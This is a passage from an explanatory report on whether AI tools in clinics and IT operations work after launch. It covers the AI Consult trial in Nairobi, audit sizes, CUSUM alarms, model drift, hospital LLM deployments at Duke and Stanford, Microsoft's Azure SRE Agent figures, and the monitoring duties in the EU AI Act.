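The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It judged 494 definitely safe and appropriate and 424 mostly so, for a combined 91.8%. It rated 40 neutral and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. For each alert, the panel recorded whether the clinician had followed the advice and whether that decision was justified.

| Clinician's response | Alerts | Justified | Not justified |
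| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followed fully | 195 | 180 | 15 |
| Followed partly | 573 | 86 | 487 |
| Not followed | 232 | 18 | 214 |
| Total | 1,000 | 284 | 716 |

The panel judged that clinicians responded wrongly to 71.6% of the most serious alerts. About two thirds of those 716 responses were partial adherence, which the panel rejected 85% of the time, almost as often as it rejected ignoring the alert altogether. A clinician who corrected a dangerous dose but skipped a recommended follow-up test could be counted the same as one who did nothing, and the published counts do not separate the two. If every partial response were acceptable, the share of unjustified responses would drop from 71.6% to 22.9%. The true share is probably between these figures, and a future trial could narrow the range by asking the panel whether the clinician dealt with the most dangerous part of the alert.

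Clinicians may sometimes have had good reasons for their decisions that the panel could not see in the record. In the 2025 survey, one clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. Njeri told NPR that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time and the rest are seldom wrong.

Clinicians showed some ability to tell good alerts from bad. They disregarded 17 of the 42 unsafe alerts (40%) and 206 of the 918 safe ones (22%). They followed nine unsafe alerts fully and 16 partly. These numbers are small, but they suggest that clinicians at Penda ignored sound advice more often than they followed bad advice. Because there were far more sound alerts than unsafe ones, ignoring sound advice also did more to limit the tool's benefit.

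The 91.8% figure covers only the alerts the tool raised. The panel did not review a matching sample of green results for dangers that AI Consult had missed, so the trial does not show what share of serious errors led to an alert. In the 2025 ratings, a fifth of green diagnoses contained an error, which suggests that the tool misses many errors, although many of those were probably minor.

### Why better decisions did not measurably change outcomes

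In the trial, too, clinicians with AI Consult kept better records. The panel rated 2,000 visits, and their odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan. However, their patients did no better.

One reason is that most people who visit these clinics recover whatever the clinician decides, as Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Raters in the first study found diagnostic errors in about a third of visits, while treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in the second. Even if a diagnostic error caused every failure, fewer than one in ten errors would have led to a failure. Removing a sixth of the errors would then have little measurable effect on patients' outcomes.

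The trial was also too small to reliably detect an effect of the size it estimated, about five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Its planners chose the number of patients to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which was a lot to expect from an advisory tool. Bilal Mateen, another of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

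Better records may also make care seem to have improved more than it did. The AI group did no better on the trial's more concrete measures. Among patients with a fever of at least 38 °C, clinicians handled antibiotics correctly for 42% in the AI group and 46% in the control group. They newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults checked in the AI group and 5.5% in the control group. Neither difference was significant, and some of these groups were small, but a tool that greatly improved decisions should have improved at least some of these results. The tool did lower spending on antibiotics by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the four cents that the LLM cost.

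The two groups were less distinct than intended. Clinicians in both worked side by side and could share what they learned, and a configuration error briefly gave some of the control group access to the tool. The trial also began four days after the 2025 rollout ended, in mostly the same clinics, so some clinicians in the control group had probably just spent 11 weeks with AI Consult and may have kept the habits they picked up. All of this would make a real benefit look smaller, as would Penda's already high standards. An earlier system of fixed rules, together with other quality work, had raised adherence to national guidelines from 40% to over 90%.

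A trial's results also depend on which outcome it measures. Fourteen days is too short to see the benefit of treating high blood pressure, and patients' behaviour can be misleading. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. People who expect an antibiotic may be satisfied when they get one they don't need, so a trial that counts return visits can make the worse decision look better.

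An average over all patients is a poor way to assess critical conclusions. The infant with the heart defect would count as one patient among thousands, and the surgery he may need could come well after day 14. Researchers could learn more about such cases by enrolling only patients with warning signs, such as chest pain or low oxygen, because serious outcomes are common enough among them to measure.

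The model is now old. The 2025 study used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and the trial used what Agweyu and colleagues call the May 2025 release. They advise treating their results as a snapshot. Newer models would probably miss fewer errors and raise fewer pointless alerts, which might make clinicians more willing to listen. But the panel considered more than nine in ten of GPT-4o's red alerts sound, and clinicians fully followed only a fifth of those. Busy clinicians would still have to act on a better model's advice, and Penda's experience in 2025 suggests that coaching and faster software can affect whether they do so as much as the quality of the advice can.

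## Observation of tools in daily use: continuous monitoring

A trial covers a few months and one or two versions of a model. Afterwards the supplier updates the model, engineers rewrite the prompt, and new illnesses or software releases change the cases. Continuous monitoring should show whether a tool still performs as well as it did in testing, and whether its reviewers still catch its mistakes.

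### What to record and track

To check a diagnosis months later, an organisation needs to know what the tool had in front of it and what people did with its answer. For each diagnosis, the log should contain:

- the versions of the model and the prompt, and the gate's threshold at the time
- the evidence the tool used, including any searches that failed
- the diagnosis in its original wording, with its confidence score
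- whether the gate passed or escalated it, what the reviewer decided and how long that took
- the later outcome, with its source and date, and "unknown" as a separate value

If the software saves only the doctor's corrected version of the tool's draft, nobody can tell afterwards that the draft was wrong. The "unknown" value prevents analysts from treating an empty outcome field as a correct diagnosis.

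Duke Health has published one of the fuller accounts of such a log. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Scout, an LLM tool that searches and summarises a patient's record and links each claim to its source. Scout does not diagnose, but a diagnostic tool would need the same kind of log. Duke records each request with its user, patient, response and citations. Each prompt that staff save for reuse has an identifier, so Duke can retest it after a model change and find everyone who used it if it proves faulty. After a security review, the team began copying the logs to a separate Duke system so that others could verify them.

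An organisation can use such a log to calculate several measures over time. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* recommends most of those in the table, along with alert volume, missing data and safety events. Each measure is ambiguous by itself.

| Measure | Example of a change | Worrying explanation | Harmless explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calibration | Diagnoses scored 0.95 are now right 90% of the time | The tool has become overconfident | Too few checked cases at that score |
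| Escalation rate | Rises from 40% to 70% | The tool no longer receives some of its data | Winter brings harder cases |
| Override rate | Falls from 34% to 13% | Reviewers have stopped checking | The tool has improved |
| Review time | Falls from four minutes to one | Reviewers are skimming | The tool presents its evidence better |
| Errors by type of case | Double among patients with chest pain | The tool fails on a dangerous group | Chance, because the group is small |

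### Errors that leave no trace

The hypothetical tool shows how misleading a log can be. It makes 200 errors in 1,000 diagnoses, with 30 among the 600 diagnoses that pass the gate and 170 among the 400 that are escalated. Suppose that the organisation counts a diagnosis as correct unless a reviewer changed it, and that reviewers never change a correct one.

| Share of escalated errors the reviewer catches | Override rate | Errors in the log | Apparent accuracy |
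| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 34% | 136 | 86.4% |
| 30% | 13% | 51 | 94.9% |

The true accuracy is 80% in both rows, so the less careful reviewer makes the tool look better. The log also contains no errors among the 600 diagnoses that passed the gate. If an analyst recalibrated the tool on this log, diagnoses scored 0.95 would get a score of 1, so the errors that pass the gate would have even higher confidence scores.

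A diagnosis that nobody has corrected may therefore still be wrong. A patient whose illness the tool missed may go to another hospital, and an engineer may repair the real fault without changing the tool's report. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* discusses AI that reports normal X-rays without a radiologist. Hospitals usually find mistakes in X-ray reports by comparing one reader's report with another's, but they cannot do this when no radiologist reads the image. Staff also report few of the harmful events that involve medical devices, so the article proposes that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that the AI has reported as normal.

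### How many audits are enough

Suppose the error rate among diagnoses that pass the gate rises from 5% to 8%. In a random audit of 100 of them, the expected number of errors rises from five to eight. Chance alone varies the count by about 2.2 errors either way, which is the standard deviation:

√(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)) = √(100 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 2.2

Three extra errors are 1.4 standard deviations above the expected number, well within ordinary variation. In an audit of 600 diagnoses, the expected number of errors rises from 30 to 48. The standard deviation is about 5.3, so the 18 extra errors are 3.4 standard deviations, which would very rarely happen by chance.

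| Audit size | Expected errors at 5% | Expected errors at 8% | Errors that trigger an alarm | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting the rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 5 | 8 | 10 or more | 3% | 28% |
| 600 | 30 | 48 | 41 or more | 3% | 87% |

These figures assume that the auditor recognises every error. If auditors catch 80% of errors, 600 audits find about 38 instead of the expected 24, a difference of three standard deviations. If they catch only 30%, they find about 14 instead of the expected nine, a difference of less than two standard deviations. Auditors therefore need more time per case than ordinary reviewers, and they should write down their own diagnosis before seeing the tool's. For critical conclusions, two auditors should work separately, because even panels of physicians often disagree about what counts as an error.

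Auditing some of the escalated cases is also worthwhile because it measures how often the reviewer corrects the tool's errors. If auditors find that the tool was wrong in 42 of 100 escalated cases and the reviewer had corrected 13 of those, the reviewer catches about 31% of errors. The organisation can then use this measured rate in its threshold formula instead of a guess.

Even 600 random audits have only a 45% chance of including a dangerous mistake that occurs once in a thousand diagnoses. An organisation can do better by sampling risky types of case more heavily and then weighting the results to correct for this. Suppose 30 of the 600 diagnoses that pass each day are headaches, and auditors check ten of these and ten of the other 570. Each error found among the headaches then counts as three errors, and each error found among the others counts as 57. The estimate of the overall error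 rate becomes less precise, but the organisation learns much more about headaches.

### A running total that raises an alarm

Auditing 600 cases at 20 a day takes a month. If the tool passes 600 diagnoses a day, the rise in its error rate from 5% to 8% would let through about 540 extra errors in that time. A *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) chart can warn sooner because it updates after every audited case. According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, researchers have already used such charts to monitor clinical AI.

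To detect a rise from 5% to 8%, the analyst starts at zero and updates the total after each audit:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + *e* − 0.064)

Here *e* is 1 if the diagnosis was wrong and 0 if it was right. Because 0.064 lies between the two error rates, the total tends to fall when 5% of diagnoses are wrong and rise when 8% are. Five errors in 100 audits lower it by about 1.4, and eight raise it by about 1.6. The total cannot go below zero, so a long period of good performance does not hide a later decline.

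The chart raises an alarm when the total reaches a line that the organisation chooses. A standard approximation gives these averages:

| Alarm line | Audits between false alarms, at 5% errors | Audits needed to detect a rise to 8% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | About 1,500 | About 200 |
| 8 | About 8,500 | About 400 |

At 20 audits a day, the lower line detects the rise in about ten days but gives a false alarm every two and a half months. The higher line takes about 20 days and gives a false alarm roughly every 14 months. For critical conclusions, the lower line is probably worth the extra false alarms, provided that staff still take each alarm seriously.

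An alarm needs an agreed response, or people will spend days debating whether the alarm is real. The quickest protective step is to raise the gate's threshold, but this lowers coverage and requires reviewers the organisation may not have. Any threshold above 0.95 would make the hypothetical tool escalate all 1,000 of its daily diagnoses. If each reviewer handles 50 a day, that takes at least 21 reviewers instead of nine. Escalating only the types of case in which the audits found errors would need fewer reviewers.

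Next, someone has to find the cause. If the log shows that the errors began with a new version of the model or prompt, the obvious remedy is to roll back to the old version, provided the supplier still offers it. Rollback doesn't help with a new illness that the old version would also misdiagnose. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* lists further responses according to risk, from recalibration and retraining to restricting or withdrawing the tool. Withdrawal can be difficult because staff who rely on an LLM can lose the skills they need when it is offline, as Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) warn in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*. They recommend that professionals regularly practise important tasks without AI.

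### Finding out what has changed

*Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* distinguishes *dataset drift*, a change in a tool's inputs, from *concept drift*, a change in what those inputs mean. The hypothetical tool's harder winter cases are an example of dataset drift, and the new illness it mistakes for a familiar one is an example of concept drift.

Dataset drift is the easier kind to detect, since software can compare this month's inputs with last month's without an expert. But changed inputs don't necessarily cause wrong diagnoses, and diagnoses can get worse while the inputs look the same. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, therefore argue for testing separately whether the data have changed and whether performance has fallen, using methods that need few expert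 labels. The data test is useful for deciding when to run extra audits, but it can't replace them.

Drift can be slow. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* examined a conventional algorithm that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to predict patients' risks, and found relatively minor drift between 2016 and 2019. Drift may be greater in hospitals with more varied patients or faster-changing care, according to the study.

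Kellogg and colleagues argue that LLMs also drift for different reasons than conventional models. A conventional model learns from the patients of particular hospitals and gets worse as new patients differ more from them. An LLM isn't tied to a particular patient population in this way, so its performance depends more on prompts, on how up to date its knowledge is, and on changes the supplier makes to the model, sometimes without announcing them. An LLM's error rate at a hospital could therefore change overnight even if the patients stay the same.

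A fixed set of test cases can detect this. Stanford Medicine's ChatEHR lets staff question an LLM about a patient's record and runs automated tasks, such as finding patients who might be suitable for hospice care. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, explain that each automated task has its own test cases, with answers from clinicians. Stanford reruns them whenever a supplier updates or retires the underlying model. It also periodically extracts some of the test patients' records again and compares them with the original copies, which can reveal that the tool has stopped receiving certain data. Such a check might have caught the unreadable radiology reports in the Johannesburg study much sooner. But old test cases cannot reveal a new illness, so they supplement random audits of current cases.

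### Thumbs up and expert checks

Many tools ask users to rate each answer with a thumbs up or down. Rating takes little effort, but few users do it. Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, collected 74,729 interactions with an LLM in a hospital's records system over about seven months. Only 1,196, or 1.6%, had a rating. Resident doctors used the system often but seldom rated it, while nurses rated it much more, so the ratings reflect nurses' work more than residents'.

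Users may give a correct answer a thumbs down because it is too long or in the wrong format. Unell and colleagues trained a model to predict rejection before the LLM answered. Its ROC-AUC was 0.62 with only the text of the question, and 0.72 when they added the user's role, the department and which LLM would answer. The ratings therefore partly reflect who is asking. The prediction could help decide which answers need extra checks, but an organisation should not use it as a confidence score for a diagnosis.

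More worryingly, users may approve answers that contain mistakes. About 5% of ChatEHR's users gave ratings, and two thirds of the ratings were positive. The share rose to 73% for summaries of a patient's history, the most common medical task. Yet when Shah and colleagues fact-checked 719 summaries from a 10% sample of conversations, they found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary, of which 0.73 had no basis in the patient's record and 1.60 contradicted it. Typical errors in an earlier sample from the pilot included events in the wrong order, confused numbers and actions attributed to the wrong person.

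Both results can be true, because the people who gave ratings may not have seen the summaries in the sample, and a summary can be useful despite a wrong date. But a hospital that relied on the ratings alone would not have known that the average summary contained two errors.

Like a log of escalated cases, clinicians' rate of agreement with a tool doesn't reveal the cases it failed to flag. For ChatEHR's hospice screening, clinicians agreed with 81% of the suggestions on which they gave feedback. That shows how often a flagged patient was a reasonable candidate, but not how many suitable patients the tool missed. Shah and colleagues add clinicians' verdicts to the test cases, which keeps the cases current. But if the additions came only from flagged patients, the test would gradually become worse at detecting missed patients.

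In April 2026, clinicians at Duke tested a Scout prompt for writing discharge summaries and found that the model sometimes misread doses described in words and added them up wrongly. The output looked plausible, and according to Yeh and colleagues, only reviewers who knew how clinicians write such notes could spot the mistake. No faulty summary had entered a patient's record. Duke added a rule telling the model to copy medication details word for word and never to calculate a dose, first to that prompt and later to Scout's general instructions, so every user benefited.

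A month later, Duke's team found a software fault. If one part of Scout failed while fetching evidence, the model could in principle have written an answer without any. The engineers moved the evidence check to just before the model answers and added two automatic tests that run before every release. The fault was so rare that clinicians comparing answers with records could easily have missed it, but the engineers could reproduce it on purpose.

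Duke requires more evidence as a prompt reaches more users. One person may use their own prompt if they check every output. For a group of up to about five, the prompt must score above 85% for accuracy, completeness and relevance on at least five patient cases. For six to 20 users, the team must evaluate at least 30 runs and assess safety as well. Wider use needs central approval and continuing automated checks. By August 2026, staff had saved 752 prompts and used them 15,322 times, and two prompts had full approval.

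The principle is sound, but the early tests are small. A prompt that gives an acceptable answer in 80% of cases still has about a one-in-three chance of succeeding in all five cases. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the thresholds. They report 80,465 requests in 11 months, which shows how much people use Scout, but they lack the complete record of incidents needed to show how often it is wrong.

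### Monitoring abilities instead of uses

A hospital with hundreds of uses for LLMs cannot run 600 audits of each. In November 2025, Kellogg and colleagues proposed *capability-based monitoring*, which groups uses by the ability they depend on. They list eight abilities: summarising, extracting information, classifying, answering questions and supporting decisions, simplifying, translating, retrieving documents, and checking other models' output.

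In one hypothetical example, a hospital uses the same LLM to summarise hospital stays, write up consultations and draft discharge instructions. The LLM occasionally leaves out information in each task, but too rarely for anyone to notice a pattern. When the hospital combines the reports of omissions from all three tasks, it finds that they occur when the input exceeds a certain length. Shortening the input solves the problem in all three.

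Combining audits from the three uses makes a shared rise in errors easier to detect. Suppose a hospital audits 200 outputs from each use, and the error rate in all three rises from 5% to 8%. Each use would have about 16 errors instead of 10, an increase of just under two standard deviations. Together they would have about 48 instead of 30, an increase of 3.4 standard deviations.

LLM judges would do most of the checking, screening outputs frequently and cheaply, and people would review the flagged ones. A related approach already works on a large scale for software that detects bleeding in the brain. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) cites a study by Rohren and others in which GPT-4o compared the software's results with radiologists' reports on 332,809 head scans from 37 practices, more scans than radiologists could realistically have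 reread.

This works because a radiologist has already written a report on each scan, but the report is an imperfect standard. Secondary review found ambiguous reports for nearly 14% of the scans on which the LLM and the detector disagreed. A bleed that both the detector and the radiologist missed produces no disagreement, so the comparison cannot find it. If radiologists see the detector's alert before they write, their reports may repeat its mistakes.

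The judges need monitoring too. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) recommends audit logs, version tracking, drift monitoring and periodic revalidation for them. It also suggests running the judge in shadow mode first, with its grades hidden from clinicians. Kellogg and colleagues call for people to "audit the auditor" at intervals. That check has to include a random sample of the outputs the judge approved, because people who look only at what it flags will miss its confident mistakes, just as they would miss those of a gate.

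Grouping audits from different tools can also hide a failure in one of them. Suppose only 20 of the 600 audits come from a rarely used tool, and its error rate jumps from 5% to 50%. The total rises from 30 errors to 39, a difference of only 1.7 standard deviations.

Kellogg and colleagues accept that very high-risk uses, such as models that recommend treatment without a person in the loop, need their own monitoring. Tools that reach critical conclusions probably do too. The shared system can still help by warning that the underlying model has changed. Nobody has yet published a test of the proposal in a working hospital, and many of its measures still need human graders.

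### Why a quick repair proves little

In IT, recovery time is the easiest outcome to measure, but a fast recovery does not show that the diagnosis was right. Suppose that in the online shop example, the tool names the full connection pool as the cause, but the on-call engineer fixes the slow query that caused it and the shop recovers within ten minutes. If the log contains only the tool's report and the recovery time, the wrong diagnosis looks correct.

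A repair can also work without anyone knowing the cause. In an example from Microsoft's manual for the Azure SRE Agent, the agent finds a slow application with high memory use, restarts it and reports that memory is back to normal. If a programming error is slowly filling the memory, the problem eventually returns. Conversely, a repair can be slow even when the diagnosis is correct, for example because a spare part takes two days to arrive.

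A better measure compares the tool's first diagnosis, in its original wording, with the cause engineers establish in a review after the incident. Ideally, the engineers should reach their conclusion before they read the tool's. It also helps to record what fixed the fault and whether it came back within, say, a month. This takes time, so an organisation could do it for every serious incident and a random sample of the rest.

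### RCACopilot and the Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft has published more figures on live use than most companies, some counting usage and others measuring accuracy. RCACopilot, which Chen and colleagues described in 2023, is an early example. For each type of alert, engineers write a *handler*, a fixed routine that collects the relevant logs and measurements. GPT-4 summarises the results, compares them with similar past incidents and names a category of root cause.

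More than 30 teams had used the data-collection part for over four years, but the LLM's predictions of the cause were much newer and were used in only one service, the system that delivers about 150 billion emails a day.

Chen and colleagues used three quarters of 653 recorded incidents as examples and tested RCACopilot on the rest. It named the right category 76.6% of the time, but scored only 0.533 on a second measure that gives every category equal weight, so it did worse on rare kinds of fault. Engineers would most want help with those faults, and tracking only the overall percentage would hide the weakness.

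More evidence did not always help: the overall score was 0.689 when the prompt included only the collected data, but 0.525 when it also included the original alert. A team that adds a data source to a working tool should therefore retest the tool as carefully as it would after changing the model.

The published evidence on RCACopilot in live use is feedback from engineers. Most were satisfied, but Chen and colleagues do not say how many replied or how often the predicted cause was right. RCACopilot also starts only when an alert goes off and a handler exists for it, so its results leave out incidents that no alert detected. Even if outcomes were recorded, someone would have to judge the predictions that were close but not exact. In one test, RCACopilot called a new kind of fault an "I/O Bottleneck", meaning trouble reading or writing data, and engineers later labelled it a full disk. Software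 that compared the labels would count this as an error, but an engineer might consider it a useful lead.

The Azure SRE Agent is Microsoft's current tool, and the company's announcements in 2026 contain larger numbers.

| Published | Figure | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March | Over 1,300 agents and 35,000 incidents "mitigated" | Usage and recovery |
| April | The same number of incidents "handled autonomously" in nine months | Usage |
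| April | 89% positive responses to root causes in one product group | Engineers' opinions |
| April | Three minutes to mitigate incidents in another group, against 40.5 hours | Speed |
| August | Over 1.5 million incidents "processed" in more than 3,000 services, "up to 50%" resolved without a person | Usage and recovery |

The March figures come from Microsoft's announcement that the agent was generally available, the April figures from *How we build and use Azure SRE Agent with agentic workflows* (AbdulAziz, 2026), and the August figures from Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026). The figures leave little doubt that engineers use the agent widely, but none of them measures how often its diagnoses are correct.

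The 89% comes closest, because it concerns the root causes themselves. The figure is for the team behind Azure Container Apps, a service for running packaged programs, and AbdulAziz says it covers over 90% of incidents. But there is no count of responses, and a positive response can mean several things. One engineer quoted by AbdulAziz praises the agent for being "spot on" in some cases and for "useful clues" in others. Both might earn a positive response, but only the first is a correct diagnosis. A useful clue is enough if an engineer continues the investigation, but not if the agent acts alone.

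The comparison of three minutes with 40.5 hours is hard to interpret because AbdulAziz does not say whether the agent and the engineers handled the same kinds of incident. If the agent handles the routine ones, its average will be short even if it is no faster at any given task. A few incidents lasting weeks could also account for much of the engineers' average.

The reported figures are also imprecise. "Processed" could include incidents that the agent only summarised before a person took over. "Up to 50%" is a maximum, perhaps from the best team, so multiplying it by 1.5 million does not give a total. The March announcement reports over 20,000 engineering hours saved a month, and the April one reports over 50,000 hours saved in nine months. These figures are consistent only if most of the saving was very recent or the two posts counted differently.

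Microsoft also reports results from customers. InEight, for example, credits the agent with an 80% reduction in time spent investigating incidents. That is a benefit if the investigations still find the right cause, but the time would also fall if the agent led engineers to stop looking too early.

### Approvals as a source of evidence

A person's approval limits the harm a wrong diagnosis can do to a live system. Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent*, a November 2026 post about new features, illustrates this with an invented incident at an online shop. The shop's agent traces slow checkouts to a network gateway that belongs to another team, and that team's agent finds a recent configuration change. The agent requests approval in the team's chat before undoing the change, because doing so would affect a live system. The networking engineer approves it, and the service recovers 14 minutes after the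 alert.

The company's settings let administrators allow an action, require approval for it or block it. Permissions are separate, so in the example the shop's agent could not have changed the gateway even if its own team had approved the change. According to Microsoft's manual, only the agent's administrators can approve actions. They may not be the people who know the failing service best.

Approvals also produce data for monitoring, since each one records a person's decision about a specific proposal. But the engineer is judging the action and may not have considered whether the diagnosis is right. A restart that causes a minute of downtime is often worth trying whatever the fault, so a high approval rate for restarts is weak evidence that the agent understands the faults. An organisation could learn much more from each approval by asking separately whether the action is acceptable and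 whether the stated cause is right, with "don't know" as a possible answer.

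## Reviews, surveys and rules: what organisations do and must do

Duke, Stanford and Microsoft have published unusually detailed accounts of the tools they run. In medicine, researchers have reviewed the published studies to find out how common monitoring of such tools is.

### Studies of clinical AI after launch

El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched four databases up to the end of February 2026 for studies of clinical AI after the development stage. They found 1,214 records, or 628 after removing duplicates. They ruled out 475 from the title and abstract and another 135 after reading the full paper, which left 18 studies. Most often, the rejected papers had no original data (36) or only described building a model and testing it internally (34).

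Only some of the 18 studies observed a tool in live use. In at least three, researchers monitored an AI that was part of routine care. One compared brain-bleed software with radiologists' reports from 37 practices and also found a probable case of automation bias. In another, consultants gave second opinions and staff tracked patients who came back. In the third, a team looked for images that never reached the software as well as for the software's own errors, and changed the routing and replaced a model as a result.

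Two more studies ran a model on current patients but hid its output from clinicians, and one model did much worse than it had on past data. The rest tested ways of detecting drift, tested tools before launch, or examined how hospitals organise oversight. El Arab and colleagues classed the LLM studies as pre-launch tests, so their review contains no direct evidence on how well anyone monitors an LLM in live care.

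The studies came from the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Australia and China, and most were from rich countries. Radiology and other imaging had the largest share. Radiology is probably easier to monitor than most of medicine, because hospitals can compare the AI's result with the radiologist's report. A clinic like Penda's, where one clinician sees the patient and nobody gives a second opinion, would have to pay for that comparison. Lack of money and staff limits monitoring even in richer systems. One of the 18 studies found that hospitals differed greatly in how they monitored AI after launch, and another found that staff shortages and trouble linking data held back the UK's health service.

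The review probably misses some of what hospitals do. El Arab and colleagues included only peer-reviewed papers in English and did not systematically search preprints, regulators' databases or companies' own reports. Duke's account of Scout, which runs to August 2026, appeared too late to be included.

Other reviews reach similar conclusions. In May, a team that included three of the same researchers published *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), a review of 25 earlier reviews. Those reviews consistently recommended monitoring after launch, but they had little evidence from tools in routine care and no settled standard for when a hospital should act on a warning. Many of them may draw on the same papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 25 independent reviews would be. An older review, *Monitoring performance of clinical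 artificial intelligence in health care*, found 39 sources, a third of them opinion papers or narrative reviews and another third simulations. Hospitals therefore have plenty of advice but very few results showing which kind of monitoring works.

### None of 12 deployments

In November, *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reported that none of the 12 studies in a review of clinical AI described a formal mechanism for clinicians to continue oversight after launch, though nearly all had involved doctors during development and testing. Yesil, a physician who founded the company that published the article, does not name the review, so readers cannot check what counted as a formal mechanism or how many of the tools were still in use.

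Yesil's finding shows only that the studies did not report monitoring after launch, not that it was "entirely absent", as Yesil concludes. Researchers writing about a tool's accuracy may have no reason to describe the committee that meets every month to discuss its errors. They may also have finished the paper before the tool had been in use for long. For example, a paper only on how accurately Scout finds facts in a record would leave out Duke's system for approving prompts.

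Guidance for researchers may contribute to the lack of reporting on oversight after launch. Evans (2026) notes that where no guidance on methods exists, researchers may use reporting guidelines instead, because these indicate what a study is expected to include. Researchers who follow a reporting checklist tend to include what is on it, and may not think to describe oversight after launch if it isn't listed.

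The sample of 12 studies is also small. If 22% of all such studies described continuing oversight, a random sample of 12 would still have about a 5% chance of containing none, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about one in five. The result doesn't measure how many hospitals have oversight, but it does mean that hospitals can't learn from these studies how others organise it.

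### Cleared devices and patients' outcomes

There are better figures on the testing of AI devices than on their oversight. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025.

| Evidence found | Devices | Share |
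| --- | --- | --- |
| Cleared or approved | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Trial results posted in the register | 12 | 0.9% |
| Results in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Tested on outcomes that matter to patients | 3 | 0.2% |

The last row covers trials whose main outcome was something like death, serious illness, hospital readmission or quality of life. For 28 of the 34 devices with trials, the main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another substitute for these. The distinction is fair because accuracy can improve without patients doing better, as the trial of AI Consult in Nairobi suggests.

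Three is probably a minimum. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials mainly through the registration numbers in the FDA's device summaries, and added an automated search of medical papers. They could easily have missed a trial that began after clearance or a paper that did not use the device's trade name. An earlier study with different methods, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, also found randomised trials for only six of 691 devices.

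The count also provides little information about LLMs. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices (78%), and most of the listed devices analyse images or signals such as heart rhythms. They usually answer a narrow question, such as whether a scan shows bleeding, and their errors are easier to define than those of a written diagnosis.

Devices that lack trials may still be subject to oversight. Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that manufacturers must report certain problems to the FDA, which also does some monitoring that it does not publish. They cite a separate analysis of 950 cleared devices in which 6% were associated with recalls, nearly half of them within a year of clearance. An organisation that can monitor a device closely for only a limited time should therefore start on the first day of use.

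### How engineers decide when to trust AI

Evidence about practice outside medicine is more limited. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026 about how their organisations decide when to trust AI in software engineering. The interviewees worked in fields such as telecoms, defence, banking, government and aviation. Two had links to energy, one as a consultant on underwater vehicles and one at a renewable energy provider.

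Bosch and colleagues propose assessing eight aspects of AI use, including human oversight, each on a five-level scale where a higher level is not automatically better. Citing earlier research, they also note that AI can produce code faster than people can review it. That may push organisations to supervise the system instead of approving each output, but a shortage of reviewers is not evidence that supervision catches errors as well as approval does.

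The interviews also show wide differences between organisations. An engineer at a software-services firm called AI "a genius junior engineer" whose work needs constant checking. At a government ministry, 94% of staff used generative AI every day while policies on it were still being written. Bosch and colleagues therefore avoid ranking organisations from beginner to advanced. They propose that the authority an organisation gives its AI should match its checks, records and staff skills, and that a mismatch causes either danger or needless delay. They present this as a hypothesis for others to test.

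Eighteen interviews cannot show what share of organisations works in any particular way. The researchers chose senior people, partly through their own contacts, and three teams ran the interviews somewhat differently. The study also covered software engineering in general, so it provides little evidence about how an on-call engineer checks a root cause.

### The EU's AI Act

The law is clearer about what organisations must do, at least in the European Union. The AI Act of 2024 attaches its heaviest duties to *high-risk* systems. It distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the *deployer*, such as a hospital, which uses it. Three of its articles relate closely to human review and monitoring.

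| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign suitable people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale |

Article 14, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, requires human oversight to aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The system must also be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it.

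Article 26 affects hospitals most directly. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". These requirements are close to Duke's four conditions for a clinician's judgement to protect patients, but the article does not mention time, unless "support" includes it.

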